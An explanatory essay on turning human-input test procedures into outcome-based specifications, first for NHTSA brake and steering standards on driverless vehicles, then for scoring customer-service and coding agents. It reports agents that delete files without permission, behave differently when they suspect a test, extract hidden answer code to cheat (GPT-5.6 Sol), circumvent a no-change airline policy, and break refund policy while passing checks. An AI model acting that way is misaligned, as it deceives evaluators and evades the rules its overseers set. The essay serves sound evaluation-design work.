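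A tester can also rebuild some real tasks in the test environment and check whether the agent behaves the same way in both. If an office agent deletes files without permission in 3% of real sessions but 0.2% of simulated sessions with the same tasks, the test understates the risk, even if the agent never mentions being tested. If the two rates match, the tester has some grounds for trusting the simulation on similar tasks. This comparison isn't available for sabotage or other rare, high-stakes situations, where there may be no real sessions to match. A clean result in those situations shows only how the agent behaved when it may have thought it was being tested.

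## Rewriting brake and steering tests for vehicles without drivers

Vehicle tests are a good example of how to rewrite a human procedure, because a car's stopping distance is much easier to measure than an agent's honesty. Many American car safety standards contain an *input-based procedure*, which prescribes what the operator must do, such as pressing a pedal with a set force. Some new vehicles have no pedals or steering wheel because they rely entirely on an *automated driving system* (ADS), the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a human driver within its permitted conditions. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has to decide which parts of each standard to turn into an *outcome-based specification*. This states the starting conditions, the required result and the limits on how to reach it, without prescribing human inputs.

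NHTSA (2019) used two of its Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS) as examples of the problem. FMVSS 135, for brakes, requires a pedal, so a car without one does not comply, even if it stops well. FMVSS 126, for electronic stability control, includes a test that requires a steering wheel. The notice listed six possible ways to test vehicles without these controls: letting the automated driving system drive normally, programming the manoeuvre in advance, having someone control the vehicle externally, simulating the test, reviewing the design documents, or testing a similar vehicle that has human controls.

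### Pedal force and stopping distance

In the basic test of FMVSS 135, the driver presses the brake pedal with a force of 65 to 500 newtons while the car coasts in neutral at 100 km/h. (The upper limit is about the weight of a 51 kg person.) The car passes if it stops within 70 m. The pedal force is an input and the stopping distance is the outcome, but the force limits also matter because the upper one presumably ensures that ordinary drivers can stop the car in time.

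The standard repeats the test with faults in the brake system and allows longer stopping distances. For example, the limit is 85 m when the antilock system fails, and 168 m when the unit that adds power to the driver's push on the pedal fails.

Stowe, Kizyma and colleagues (2025), in *FMVSS Considerations for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems*, report experiments that Virginia Tech ran for NHTSA to find out whether other inputs could replace the pedal. They modified a 2013 Cadillac SRX so that they could brake it in three ways:

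1. A driver used the normal pedal.
2. A driver in the front passenger seat used substitute controls, a steering wheel and pedals made for computer games.
3. A program sent commands directly to the car's motion controller.

They tested the car with working brakes, with the engine off and with a failed antilock system, and ran each condition eight times with each method. The standard deviation of the stopping times was at most 8% of the mean for the normal and substitute controls, and at most 3% for the programmed commands.

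All three methods could carry out the procedure, but the braking differed. In the full-speed tests, a professional driver using the normal pedal held the deceleration near 5 m/s². With the game pedal, which gave no feeling of resistance, the same driver's deceleration rose from about 4 to 6 m/s² during the stop. One of the companies that repeated the tests on its own vehicles had an operator brake with a remote control. Of the operator's two stops with working brakes, one took about 50% more time than the programmed stops and the other about 50% less.

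The small spread in the program's results shows that it braked consistently, but it could still have been braking incorrectly. In the full-speed results that Stowe and colleagues plot, the programmed stop with working brakes was about 1 m/s² gentler than the two programmed stops with faults, and took a second longer.

### A programmed stop that only tests the pass mark

A program has no foot, so the researchers had to replace the pedal force with something else. They told the car to decelerate at 5.5 m/s², which they describe as roughly the constant deceleration needed to comply with the standard. The distance a car needs to stop at a steady deceleration is:

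d = v² / 2a

Here v is the starting speed and a is the deceleration. A speed of 100 km/h is 27.8 m/s, so the distance is 27.8² / (2 × 5.5), or about 70 m, which is the pass mark. A car that can brake at 9 m/s² could stop in about 43 m, but under this command it takes 70 m, the same as a car that can brake no harder than 5.5 m/s².

Elsewhere Stowe and colleagues give the target as 0.6 g (5.9 m/s²), which implies a stop in about 66 m. This target has the same problem, and they acknowledge that it may not be the hardest the vehicle could brake in an emergency.

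A car that stops in 70 m meets the certification limit even if its program never brakes hard. But hard braking can lock the wheels or make a car slide sideways, and a test without it won't reveal either problem. Such a test has construct underrepresentation, because it leaves out emergency braking at the car's limit.

### A fault that made the car stop sooner

The meaning of the tests with faults also changed. Three companies developing driverless vehicles took part. One cut the power to its vehicle's main brake unit just before the programmed stop, and the vehicle stopped sooner than it did without the fault. The standard allows 168 m for a stop with this fault, instead of 70 m, on the assumption that the fault makes braking much worse.

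This happened because the vehicle had two brake systems with different programs. The main system eased off as the vehicle slowed, to make the stop comfortable for passengers. The backup braked as hard as it could. Similarly, when another company's engineers cut the high-voltage supply to their vehicle, it braked more than twice as hard as in a normal stop and stopped in a shorter distance.

So the fault test confirmed that the vehicle had a working backup, but it didn't measure degraded braking. It also showed that the normal run had not measured the vehicle's best braking.

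Confirming that the backup works is useful, but the old limit is too loose for that purpose. A car can meet the 168 m limit with a steady deceleration of only 2.3 m/s². A backup in poor condition that took 160 m would pass, even if the main system stopped the same vehicle in 60 m. The limit made sense when losing power assistance meant the driver had to brake unaided. For a vehicle with a full second system, it would be better to tighten the limit or test a different fault. Perhaps testers should look for a single failure that affects both systems, such as the loss of a shared power supply or computer.

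Stowe and colleagues also found that the timing of the fault matters. In the old procedure, the tester usually introduces the fault before the run, and the driver ignores the warning light. An ADS may not move if it detects a brake fault, so the two companies introduced the fault at about the moment braking began. In one run, a person triggered the fault slightly too early, and the recording missed the switch from one system to the other. Triggering the fault by software avoids this problem.

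A vehicle that refuses to set off with faulty brakes has produced a safe result, but the original procedure has no way to score it. Introducing the fault once the vehicle is moving changes the test from driving with a known fault to responding to a sudden one, which is probably closer to what passengers need to know.

The third company avoided translation by building a removable steering wheel and pedals for its driverless vehicle. The controls felt much like ordinary ones, and a driver could reduce the pedal force when the wheels began to slip. But the company had not finished connecting them to the vehicle's electronics, so it could demonstrate them only at about 25 mph with the antilock system off. Stowe and colleagues point out that such a connection could also give attackers a way into the vehicle.

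### Turning a steering wheel that isn't there

Electronic stability control (ESC) brakes individual wheels to stop a car from spinning out. The test procedure in NHTSA's *Standard No. 126; Electronic stability control systems* (2014) already uses a machine to turn the steering wheel, so no human has to steer, but the car must still have a steering wheel.

In the first stage of the procedure, the car travels at 80 km/h while the machine turns the wheel slowly, at 13.5 degrees a second. The tester records A, the steering-wheel angle at which the car's sideways acceleration reaches 0.3 g. In the second stage, the machine steers one way and then the other, holds the wheel at the second peak for half a second, and straightens it. It repeats this maneuver with a steering amplitude that starts at 1.5A and increases by 0.5A each time. The final amplitude is 6.5A or 270°, whichever is greater, up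 to a maximum of 300°.

One formula in the research report by Stowe and colleagues differs from the regulation. It bases the steps on the first amplitude instead of on A, and ends at the lesser of two limits instead of the greater. If A is 20°, the amplitude under the regulation starts at 30° and rises in steps of 10° to 270°. Under the formula, it would rise in steps of 15° and end at 195°, so the tester would leave out the most demanding runs. Another equation in the report gives the steps correctly. The regulation is the better starting point for anyone rewriting the test.

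The pass marks concern the car's movement. One second after the steering ends, the car's *yaw rate*, the speed at which its heading changes, must be no more than 35% of its peak during the second swerve, and after 1.75 seconds no more than 20%. In runs at 5A or above, a car weighing up to 3,500 kg when fully loaded must also move at least 1.83 m sideways within 1.07 seconds of the start of steering. Without the sideways requirement, a system could pass by hardly letting the car turn.

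The Virginia Tech team tried controlling the swerve by the angle of the front wheels and by the movement of the steering rack, the bar that pushes the wheels left or right. They converted each measurement into an equivalent steering-wheel angle and compared runs that were nearly equal. The peaks below come from dividing the 35% thresholds in their results by 0.35:

| What the program controlled | Equivalent steering-wheel angle | Angle in the matching steering-wheel run | Peak yaw rate, degrees per second (steering-wheel run in brackets) |
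|---|---|---|---|
| Angle of the inside front wheel | 123.3° | 120° | 38.0 (38.2) |
| Average angle of both front wheels | 59.2° | 60° | 17.5 (17.1) |
| Movement of the steering rack | 235.4° | 240° | 52.7 (48.8) |

One second after the steering ended, the yaw rate in all these runs was 0.4 degrees per second or less, far below the limit. The rack run peaked about 8% higher than its match, even though its equivalent angle was slightly smaller. The table has only one pair of runs for each method, so the difference may be due to chance.

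### Why the same multiples gave a gentler test

The Virginia Tech results suggest that multiples of A don't work in every unit, even though A comes from the car's own behaviour. Replacing "steering-wheel angle" with "front-wheel angle" throughout the regulation may therefore not work.

On the Cadillac, A was about 31° at the steering wheel and 1.5° at the inside front wheel. The front-wheel run in the table used 7.5°, five times the front-wheel value, but it matched a steering-wheel run of 120°, only about four times the steering-wheel value. The other two methods show the same pattern. For example, nine times the rack value matched about eight times the steering-wheel value. A rule that kept the multiples but changed the unit would therefore produce gentler swerves, and a weaker stability system might pass.

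Stowe and colleagues calculated their conversions with the car standing still. When they compared those conditions with the track tests, the differences were larger and less predictable at the front wheels than at the rack, probably because joints and rubber bushings between the steering wheel and the road flex under load.

The fixed limits of 270° and 300° are also a problem because converting them to front-wheel angles requires a steering ratio, the number of degrees the steering wheel turns for each degree at the front wheels. The ratio was 16.44 for the Cadillac and 16.81 for one company's vehicle after the company fitted a steering wheel. A vehicle designed without a steering wheel has no ratio of its own, so its manufacturer could choose one that made the final run easier. The regulator would have to set the end point another way, perhaps as a front-wheel angle or a level of sideways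 acceleration.

The timing rules also depend on the steering wheel. The clock for the sideways movement starts when the wheel has turned 5°, and the clock for the yaw rate starts when the wheel returns to zero. A translated test has to replace these two events as well as the steering command.

One company used a different substitute for the first stage. Its program increased the sideways acceleration by 0.16 g per second instead of turning the wheel by 13.5 degrees a second. The company chose 0.16 g per second because about half the vehicles it had assessed showed roughly that increase in the ordinary test. This may suit those vehicles, but the other half could get a different value of A.

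The same company also checked whether a translated test could still detect a bad vehicle. It controlled the swerve from the pinion, the small gear that moves the rack, and deliberately varied the size and timing of the second swerve. With stability control on, the car met both yaw-rate limits in all 14 runs. With it off, the car exceeded at least one limit in eight of 11 runs, including all four with the largest second swerve. Small errors in the steering pattern therefore didn't hide the effect of stability control, at least in this car.

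### The June 2026 proposal

On June 26, 2026, NHTSA proposed changes to the brake standard. The table draws on summaries by two law firms, Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) and Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026):

| Part of the standard | Current rule | Proposal for vehicles without manual controls |
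|---|---|---|
| Stopping distance | 70 m from 100 km/h in the basic test | Keep |
| Brake controls | Foot pedal, and a hand or foot control for the parking brake | Drop; systems on board must activate the brakes |
| Strength of the input | Limits on pedal force | Replace with the manufacturer's specification |
| Start of the stopping distance | Force reaches the pedal | Replace with the moment the ADS transmits an electronic braking command |
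| Brake warning light | Visible to the driver | Translate: visible from every seat |
| Light showing that the parking brake is on | Required | Drop, because the ADS monitors the parking brake |
| Parking brake | Friction type, held on mechanically, holds for five minutes on a 20% slope | Drop the friction requirement (for all vehicles) and keep the rest |

The on-board requirement rules out designs in which the braking signal can come only from outside the vehicle. Vehicles with both an ADS and manual controls would still have to meet all the existing requirements.

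The new starting point for measuring stopping distance looks like a fair equivalent of the old one, because both exclude the time that the driver or ADS takes to decide to brake. The regulator still needs to specify which electronic message counts as the command, because a command may pass through more than one computer on its way to the brakes. At 100 km/h a car travels 2.8 m in a tenth of a second, so starting the measurement one message later could turn a narrow failure into a pass.

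At a law firm's request, NHTSA extended the public comment deadline from July 27 to August 26 (NHTSA, 2026). The current standard applies until a final rule takes effect, so a manufacturer that wants to leave out the pedal before then needs an exemption.

### Requirements whose purpose disappears

Some requirements can be dropped rather than rewritten. FMVSS 102 requires a display of the gear positions and the selected gear. NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) proposed dropping this requirement for vehicles without manual controls. The display is meant to keep drivers from choosing the wrong gear or forgetting which one the car is in. In these vehicles, the ADS selects the gear and already has that information, so no driver can make either mistake.

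Brakes are different because passengers and pedestrians need a car to stop no matter who or what is driving. NHTSA also considered whether the gear display helps anyone besides a driver, and concluded that it doesn't show people in or around the vehicle what the vehicle will do next. That seems right for passengers. A firefighter about to push a stalled car might want to know whether it is in park, but a display designed for the driver's seat is not an obvious way to show them.

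NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 103 and FMVSS No. 104* (2026), another proposal in the same series, would exempt vehicles without manual controls from the requirements for windshield-clearing equipment. A proposed change to the tire standard only adjusts the wording, so that manufacturers can put the tire information placard on the left side of a vehicle that has no "driver's side".

Together with the brake and steering tests, these cases suggest four choices for each requirement:

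| Choice | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | The requirement describes a result that people still need | Stopping within 70 m |
| Drop | Its only purpose was to help a human operator | Gear display |
| Translate | The purpose remains, and a direct substitute does the same job | Placard on the left instead of the driver's side |
| Replace | The purpose remains, but a direct substitute would measure something else | Brake-failure test for a vehicle with a full backup |

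### Who defines the hardest stop

A tester can apply the same range of forces to any car's brake pedal, but under the proposal each manufacturer would specify its own input. Ganesh Shete, a compliance specialist writing in Automotive Testing Technology International, notes that the industry hasn't agreed which electronic signal is equivalent to a driver's panic stop. It could be a target deceleration, a request for braking torque or a position for the part that pressurises the brake fluid.

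A manufacturer could choose a command just strong enough to meet the limit, which would repeat the problem with 5.5 m/s². Worse, it could choose a very strong command that the ADS never uses on the road, so the vehicle would be certified for braking that passengers won't get. This risk is realistic, because two of the companies in the Virginia Tech tests had deliberately made normal braking gentler than the vehicle could manage.

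A reasonable rule would be to test with the strongest command the production software gives in an emergency. The manufacturer would have to document when the software gives that command, and the regulator could compare the test with records of emergency stops on the road.

Independent testing would still be harder than it is now. Testers can press a pedal without the manufacturer's help, but Stowe and colleagues expect that they will need that help to send commands to a driverless vehicle, at least in the near term. Testers can measure the vehicle's response without relying on the manufacturer by fitting separate instruments for speed and distance, as one of the companies suggested for the steering test.

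### Whether software may make up for fading brakes

Brakes become less effective when they get hot. Under the current standard, testers heat the brakes and then stop the vehicle twice from 100 km/h. At least one of the stops must be within 89 m. One of the force limits in the hot test is the average pedal force from the cold test, so testers can see how much braking is lost at the same pedal force.

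A controller that aims for a fixed deceleration increases the brake pressure as the brakes fade, until it reaches the target. Shete asks whether this compensation is part of the system under test, or whether testers should switch it off to see the condition of the brakes themselves. He says the proposal doesn't answer this question.

Whether the test should allow compensation depends on what the result is meant to show. Compensation belongs in a test of whether the vehicle stops in time with hot brakes, provided that the software compensates the same way on the road. But it makes the score too high if the test is meant to show that the brakes resist heat. Stopping in time seems more important for road safety, though a vehicle that needs nearly all its available pressure to stop in 85 m has little in reserve for a longer hill or a heavier load. The tester can assess both claims by leaving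 compensation on, recording the pressure, and reporting how much more pressure the hot stop needed than the cold one.

### Other people who use the brakes

AAMVA (2026), which represents the officials who run vehicle registration and driver licensing in the United States and Canada, objects that manual controls also serve people other than the driver. Police officers and firefighters have used them to handle vehicles in emergencies, and passengers may need to stop a vehicle. AAMVA asks NHTSA to settle how on-board braking and any passenger stop control will work together before it removes the requirement for manual controls.

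NHTSA also has a safety reason for allowing manufacturers to remove the pedal, since a passenger could press it by accident and override the ADS. But the agency says it is "taking no position at this time" on how a passenger should be able to tell the vehicle to stop. It plans to rely on its powers over safety defects for now and on standards for ADS performance later.

The association has identified a real gap, but keeping the pedal may not be the best way to fill it. A pedal alone wouldn't let a firefighter steer a stalled car out of an ambulance's way. A separate requirement could specify a result instead of a control. For example, it could require that a trained responder be able to stop the vehicle, keep it from moving and release it for towing within a set time, without calling the operator. A similar requirement could cover a stop button for passengers. If the pedal is removed before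 the new requirements take effect, responders and passengers may have neither protection for a time.

The Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO (2026), a federation of transport unions, wants NHTSA to withdraw the proposal and first set enforceable standards for driverless vehicles as a whole. It cites the agency's July 2026 letter to developers, which described vehicles driving into emergency scenes and blocking ambulances.

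Those incidents show vehicles failing to recognise when to stop, not weak brakes. FMVSS 135 has never tested that recognition. It could leave the decision to the driver, who had to pass a separate driving test. NHTSA acknowledges, in a passage that Sidley quotes, that the proposal doesn't address whether a vehicle brakes appropriately in a given situation. NHTSA is developing separate standards for real-world driving. Until those exist, passing FMVSS 135 is evidence about the brakes, but not about whether the ADS will use them in time.

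### Rules for rewriting a procedure

These cases suggest some rules for rewriting other tests that prescribe human inputs:

1. **List everyone who relies on a requirement before dropping it.** The operator may not be the only one. If someone else needs the same control or display, write a requirement for that person first.
2. **Set the new command by what the system will do in use.** A command calculated from the pass mark can show only that the system reaches the pass mark.
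3. **Check old limits against the new design.** A limit that was strict for one kind of machine may be easy for another, as 168 m is for a vehicle with a second brake system.
4. **Convert measurements under working conditions.** Check the multiples, the fixed values and the events that start and stop the clock, preferably on several different vehicles.
5. **Decide how to score a safe refusal.** A brake-fault test could accept either a stop within the limit or a vehicle that won't set off, but it should record which one happened. A vehicle that refuses to move without any fault should not pass.
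6. **Try the new test on something that ought to fail.** For stability control, this means switching the system off. For brakes, it could mean reducing the available pressure until the car can no longer stop within 70 m, then checking that the test detects it.
7. **Write down what the human operator used to contribute.** Each contribution, such as noticing an ambulance or ignoring a false warning, needs its own test or a clear statement that the score doesn't cover it.

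## Writing outcome checks for software agents

Companies often give customer-service staff a script that lists which screens to open, what to ask and what to click. A test based on such a script can wrongly fail a software agent, which may have no screen to open or may reach the right result another way, much as a brake test that requires a pedal can wrongly fail a vehicle that brakes without one. An outcome-based specification needs five parts: a starting state, a required end state, forbidden effects, limits on means and resources, and a rule for accepting solutions that the test designer did not foresee.

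### A refund specification

Suppose a customer wants a refund for a $60 order because the kettle arrived cracked. The shop refunds damaged goods for 30 days after delivery, and a supervisor must approve any refund over $100.

| Part | Clerk's script | Outcome-based specification |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Log in and open the Orders screen | The order arrived 9 days ago and has no refund yet. The agent has the policy and tools for reading orders, paying refunds and sending messages. The customer has the order number and a photo of the damage. |
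| Required end state | Click "Refund", choose "Damaged", type 60, click "Confirm" | Refunds on this order total $60, all to the original card. The customer has a message giving the correct amount. |
| Forbidden effects | None listed | No change to any other order or account. No other customer's details in the conversation. No false promises. |
| Limits on means and resources | Ask for the postcode; use only the Refund screen; finish within 10 minutes | Confirm the customer's identity before paying. Get approval for anything over $100. Do not open the scoring files or contact other runs. One attempt, at most $0.50 of computation. |
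| Unforeseen solutions | Any departure from the script fails | The manager responsible for refunds reviews them under a procedure fixed beforehand. |

The starting state includes the customer, usually played by another language model. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study by Seshadri and colleagues in which the choice of that model changed agents' success rates by up to 9 percentage points. The specification should therefore name the model and the facts it is given.

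The required end state has to cover every acceptable result. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) includes this rule in its Agentic Benchmark Checklist. An agent might refund $50 for the kettle and $10 for delivery separately, so the table gives a total rather than a single payment. The check should also test for the result itself, not a sign of it. CVE-Bench, a test of hacking skill, used to pass certain attacks if a command to pause the database appeared in its log, whether or not the database had paused. Zhu and colleagues found that this raised scores by 32.5 percentage points.

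Testers using the checklist also compare the things that should not have changed. Otherwise an agent could refund the kettle, cancel a stranger's order by mistake and still pass.

The software may already enforce some limits. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) distinguishes tools that block forbidden actions from tools that carry them out. If the refund tool rejects anything over $100, the agent can't break that rule, so the test can't show whether the agent would have followed it. The tools in the test should be exactly as strict as the ones the agent will use at work.

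A specification meant to check outcomes can easily end up requiring scripted steps as well. The refund example in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* checks that the agent resolved the ticket and processed the refund, but it also requires calls to three named tools. One of these verifies the customer's identity, which is a safeguard. Another sends a confirmation, and requiring that call would fail an agent that gave the customer the same information in the chat.

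### Scoring 100 episodes

Suppose an agent handles 100 refund requests, and an automated check compares the final database with a stored answer each time. The check passes 80 of them. A reviewer reads all 100 records and finds that the agent broke policy in 12 of the 80, for example by paying before it knew who the customer was. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls these "corrupt successes". The reviewer also finds five valid solutions among the 20 failures, such as refunds made in two payments.

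| What happened | Check passes | Check fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed within the rules | 68 | 5 | 73 |
| Completed by breaking policy | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Not completed | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The agent completed the task in 85 episodes, 73 of them within the rules. The score of 80 matches neither number. As a test of whether the agent handles refunds within the rules, the check gave the wrong verdict in 17 episodes. It passed 12 of the 27 episodes that should have failed and failed 5 of the 73 that should have passed. These errors partly cancel, so the score is only 7 points above 73.

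Errors like these can also reverse a ranking. A second agent that completed 76 episodes, all within the rules and in the expected way, would score 76 and rank below the first, even though it is better at the job.

A tester who can't read every record can read all the failures and a random sample of the passes. The sample has to be fairly large. If the tester reads 20 of the 80 passes and finds three violations, the best estimate is 12 violations among all 80, but the true number could plausibly be from 4 to 28.

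### Credit for doing nothing

In some tasks on τ-bench, the simulated customer-service test, the right answer is to refuse. The scoring program checked these mainly by confirming that the database had not changed. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent returning only empty replies passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o had passed 35% of the airline tasks. Some other tasks only required the reply to contain certain text, so an agent that printed the whole database could pass 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks.

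The database should be unchanged after a correct refusal, but an unchanged database doesn't show that the agent looked up the order or read the policy. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment-banking work, avoids this problem because an agent has to produce files to score any points. Requiring files doesn't work for refusals, because there may be nothing to produce except a correct explanation.

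For refunds, it is better to write tasks in pairs. In one, the kettle arrived 9 days ago, and in the other it arrived 45 days ago. The agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly. An agent that does nothing then scores zero, and so does one that refunds everybody. An agent that decides by coin toss passes one pair in four on average. Testers should run simple agents like these before any real one and publish their scores alongside the others.

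### A solution nobody had planned for

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes a task from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, in which a customer wants to move a basic economy flight by two days. The airline's policy forbids changes to basic economy flights, and the benchmark's designers had set refusal as the correct answer. But the policy lets any customer change cabin and allows flight changes in the other cabins. Claude Opus 4.5 worked out that it could upgrade the customer for a fee and then move the flight. The benchmark scored this as a failure.

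Whether the agent's solution was legitimate depends on why the airline has the rule. If the rule is meant to make people pay more for flexibility, the customer has now paid, but if it is meant to prevent changes altogether, the agent has got around it. Anthropic's announcement calls the solution legitimate, but its system card for the same model says that the solution led to an outcome "the policy was designed to prevent". The system card adds that the behaviour disappeared when the policy explicitly ruled out every route to a change.

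The benchmark's reference solutions aren't consistent on this point. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) mentions another τ²-bench airline task whose reference solution upgrades a basic economy booking and then changes the flights.

Anthropic also made a corrected version of the airline tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70.1% and 70% on the original version, and 87.8% and 77.4% on the corrected one. These results show that a faulty answer key can hide a large difference between two models. The corrections covered several kinds of fault, so the effect of the loopholes alone can't be worked out from these scores.

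For the refund test, the procedure in the fifth part of the specification could be:

1. The manager responsible for refunds reads the record of every failed episode in which the agent claims to have solved the problem, and a random sample of the passes. Without the sample, reviews could only raise scores.
2. The manager doesn't know which agent produced the record, and decides whether the shop would accept the same actions from an employee who had explained them openly.
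3. The ruling applies to every agent's runs, including earlier ones.
4. The tester adds the ruling to the next version of the specification.

### Code that passes its tests

A program can run a software agent's code to check whether it works, but code that passes the tests may still not be acceptable to a project's maintainers. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified asks agents to fix reported problems in open-source projects, then runs tests on the result. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three of these projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests.

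That estimate accounts for the maintainers' inconsistency. They also reviewed human-written fixes that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them, so METR divided the agents' approval rates by 0.68. After this adjustment, the agents' approval rates were still about 24 percentage points below their test scores.

Some of the rejected fixes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, which more thorough tests could have caught. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. These working fixes count as failures only if the claim is that a project could use the code as it stands. METR also notes that the agents had one attempt, whereas human contributors usually get comments and try again. It adds that the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

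In an earlier and much smaller study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human-written tests in 38% of its runs on 18 tasks. METR staff read 15 of its submissions, four of which had passed, and judged that none was ready to use. They estimated that the four that had passed would take 26 minutes each to fix on average, compared with 1.3 hours for a person to do a typical task from scratch.

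Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the harder benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests passed incomplete fixes, while others required details that weren't in the instructions. OpenAI explains that the original developers wrote the tests to check one particular change, not to define what any solution must do.

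### What different scorers miss

There are three common ways to score an episode. *End-state scoring* compares the final state with the required one. *Process scoring* checks the record of what the agent did against a set of rules. In *judge-based scoring*, a language model reads the record and gives a verdict. Companies often use judges for deployed agents because nobody has written a correct answer for each real customer's request.

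*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared these methods on 2,160 episodes from τ²-bench's airline and retail sections. The end-state scores came from the benchmark's own program, which Im calls native scoring. The process check covered only whether the agent had changed the database and whether the task called for a change. Two people labelled 120 of the episodes without seeing any of the automated verdicts. They judged whether the agent had handled the request correctly, whether it had followed the policy, and whether it had been right to change the database or leave it alone.

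The main judge, GPT-4.1 mini, gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of episodes but agreed with native scoring on only 56.2%. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that native scoring failed. The human labels suggest that most of this difference was leniency. In 11 of the labelled episodes, the agent had made a change that the policy did not allow, such as cancelling a booking that the customer had no right to cancel:

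| Scorer | Agreement with people on whether the agent handled the request correctly | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native scoring | 82% | 0 | 9 |
| Simple process check | 77% | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini as judge | 60% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 62% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | 74% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 58% | 0 | 40 |

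The process check was almost certain to catch the 11 forbidden changes, because Im defined them as changes made when the task called for none, which is what the check detects. A fairer comparison uses all 53 episodes in which people thought the agent had made the wrong decision about the database. The process check caught 24 of these, GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught 34, and native scoring caught 40. In most of the episodes the process check missed, a change was due but the agent got its content or timing wrong.

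Giving the policy to the GPT-4.1 mini judge made almost no difference, while the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol judge, when given the policy, rejected most of the good episodes along with the bad ones. Whether a judge tends to accept bad episodes or reject good ones can therefore change with the model or the prompt, so a tester needs to check each combination against human labels before relying on it.

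None of the four main scorers did better on policy compliance than a rule that always answers "compliant", which would match the human labels about 69% of the time. The two people who labeled the episodes also found compliance hard to judge, agreeing on 65% of episodes at first and 74% after settling on a clearer criterion. They were Im and a colleague, so two strangers might have agreed even less. A better scorer probably won't help much until the policy is clearer.

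### Whether scoring errors compound

Caban argues that errors at different stages of an evaluation multiply:

V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

Here V₁ is the validity of the tasks, V₂ the validity of the simulated users and V₃ the validity of the scoring, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If the three stages lose 30%, 20% and 25% of their validity, total validity is at most 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.42.

Caban calls this a heuristic rather than a theorem, and it is more useful as a warning than as a calculation. If validity means the share of episodes without an error, the 42% is right when errors at the three stages are independent. If the errors overlap as much as possible, 70% of episodes are error-free, and if they never overlap, only 25% are. Errors can also cancel in the total, as the 12 false passes and five false failures partly did in the refund example. Caban could not estimate V₃ for any of the benchmark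 set-ups he examined. Three of the four benchmarks use a single fixed scoring rule, so there is no second scorer to compare it with. The fourth relies partly on a language model as grader, and nobody had published a comparison of that grader with human scorers.

In his survey of 55 papers on agent evaluation, 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between scorers. For scores used to decide whether to deploy a system, he recommends a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That is a sensible minimum, but scorers can agree and still be wrong, as Im's very consistent judge was.

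### How to count forbidden shortcuts

A specification also has to say what happens to the score when an agent breaks a limit. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted these runs:

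| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Counting the runs as failures shows what the model achieved within the rules, but it may understate the model's ability, since the model might have been able to do the task without cheating. Counting them as successes treats finding a hidden answer as equivalent to many hours of programming. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

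For most purposes, the best default is to count runs in which the agent took a shortcut as failures, as long as the tester reports their number separately. A company deciding whether to trust an agent with its refund system would want to know about these runs even if the agent could have done the work without the shortcut. The tester should choose how to count them before seeing any results, then close the shortcut and run the affected tasks again.

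Closing shortcuts is worthwhile even if no agent has used them yet. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) argues that a benchmark's validity can't depend on an agent declining an available shortcut. It recommends keeping the scoring files out of the agent's reach, generating new secret test data for each run, and auditing again whenever the harness or the scoring changes. In a test described in *Automating ML for Science* (2026), a second agent also reads every record for signs of gaming, and the researchers checked its verdicts against human judgement.

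### When to score the process

End-state scoring takes less work than reading records and is less likely to penalise an unusual method, so it is a good place to start. It isn't enough in three situations.

In the first case, the test is meant to measure whether the agent follows the rule. A shop can't tell from the final database whether an agent confirmed a customer's identity before paying a refund, because a genuine customer gets the same $60 either way. *PolicyGuard* (2026) examined the 43 requirements in τ²-bench's airline policy and found that checking 29 of them requires the conversation or the agent's earlier lookups.

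In the second case, the end state doesn't show the harm. An agent might read another customer's records or promise a delivery date that it made up. Im cites Rabinovich and colleagues, who studied τ²-bench's airline tasks and found that 8–17% of the actions that changed the database broke policy even though the final state was correct.

The third case is when a serious failure is too rare to show up in the results. Suppose an agent skips the identity check in 5% of episodes, and one caller in 1,000 is an impostor. The agent will then pay an impostor about once in 20,000 episodes, so 100 test episodes will almost certainly contain no such payment, but they have a 99.4% chance of containing at least one skipped check. The tester can also add impostors to the test, which shows the harm directly but only for the kinds of impostor the tester thought of.

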